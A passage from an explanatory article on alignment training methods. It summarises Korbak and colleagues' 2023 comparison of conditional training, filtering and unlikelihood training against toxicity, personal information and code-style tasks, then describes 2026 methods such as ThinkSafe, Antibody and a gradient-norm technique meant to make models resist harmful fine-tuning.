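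*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with others by training models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. The models had only 124 million parameters. Automatic scorers identified toxic sentences, personal information such as phone numbers, and lines of Python code that broke a style guide.

Conditional training gave the best balance. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. Across the three tasks, it was the only method never beaten by another on both alignment and general ability at once. Filtering out bad documents also worked well, and it reduced code style violations more than conditional training did. But on the personal information and code tasks, filtering moved the model furthest from the much larger GPT models used to measure general ability. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted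 regression, whose weights are also positive, improved the text only slightly and clearly reduced ability.

Unlikelihood training was the only method in the comparison that trained the model to make bad text less likely, and its results depended heavily on the task. On the toxicity task, it reduced toxicity substantially and resisted hostile prompts better than any other method, but its accuracy on a reading test was very low. On the personal information task, it kept its reading accuracy but removed little of the unwanted text and was the most vulnerable to hostile prompts. It also scored lowest at writing working code.

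A possible reason is that a few distinctive words make a sentence toxic, while a phone number or a badly spaced line of code is made of ordinary characters. Korbak and colleagues penalised every token in a bad sentence or line, so for phone numbers and code, most of the penalty fell on tokens that the model needs elsewhere. They didn't test this explanation.

In the same experiments, learning from the labels from the start worked better than adding them later. For personal information, conditional training throughout gave a score of 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for a model trained normally on half the data and then fine-tuned with feedback on an equal amount. Unwanted behavior seems to be harder to remove than to prevent, at least in models of this size.

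### Recent safety methods

Several methods from 2026 handle unsafe responses without giving them a plain negative weight. *ThinkSafe* (2026) discards them. A reasoning model answers harmful prompts under an instruction that encourages refusal, a separate safety model checks the answers, and the reasoning model learns to imitate only those that pass. Because the reasoning model wrote these answers itself, training shouldn't have to change it much.

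*Antibody* (2026) addresses fine-tuning on customer data that may contain harmful examples. It gives each example a weight that depends on how likely the model is to give the example's answer rather than a refusal. A well-aligned model is more likely to refuse a harmful request, so harmful examples get small weights and have little effect on training. If the model drifts toward answering such requests, these weights grow and the protection weakens. *Antibody* therefore adds an earlier training stage that simulates this drift and trains the model to keep refusing.

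*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) comes closest to a signed weight. It computes the gradient g_h of the loss on harmful examples, takes a small trial step of length ε that makes the model more harmful, and computes the gradient again, g̃_h. The final update adds the difference to the gradient g_s from safety data:

g_final = g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h)

The harmful examples have a weight of +λ at the current parameters and −λ at the trial parameters, so most of their direct effect on the update cancels. For a small ε, what remains is approximately ε times the gradient of ‖g_h‖. Training therefore shrinks the harmful gradient, which leaves an attacker a smaller gradient to use. Because a gradient's length can't fall below zero, this term doesn't make the loss unbounded again.

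A small gradient does not by itself make a model safe. For a single token with a free logit, the gradient is smallest when the model is certain to produce that token, so the added term alone would favour the harmful answer. The safety data have to keep the model refusing, while the added term makes the model harder to change.
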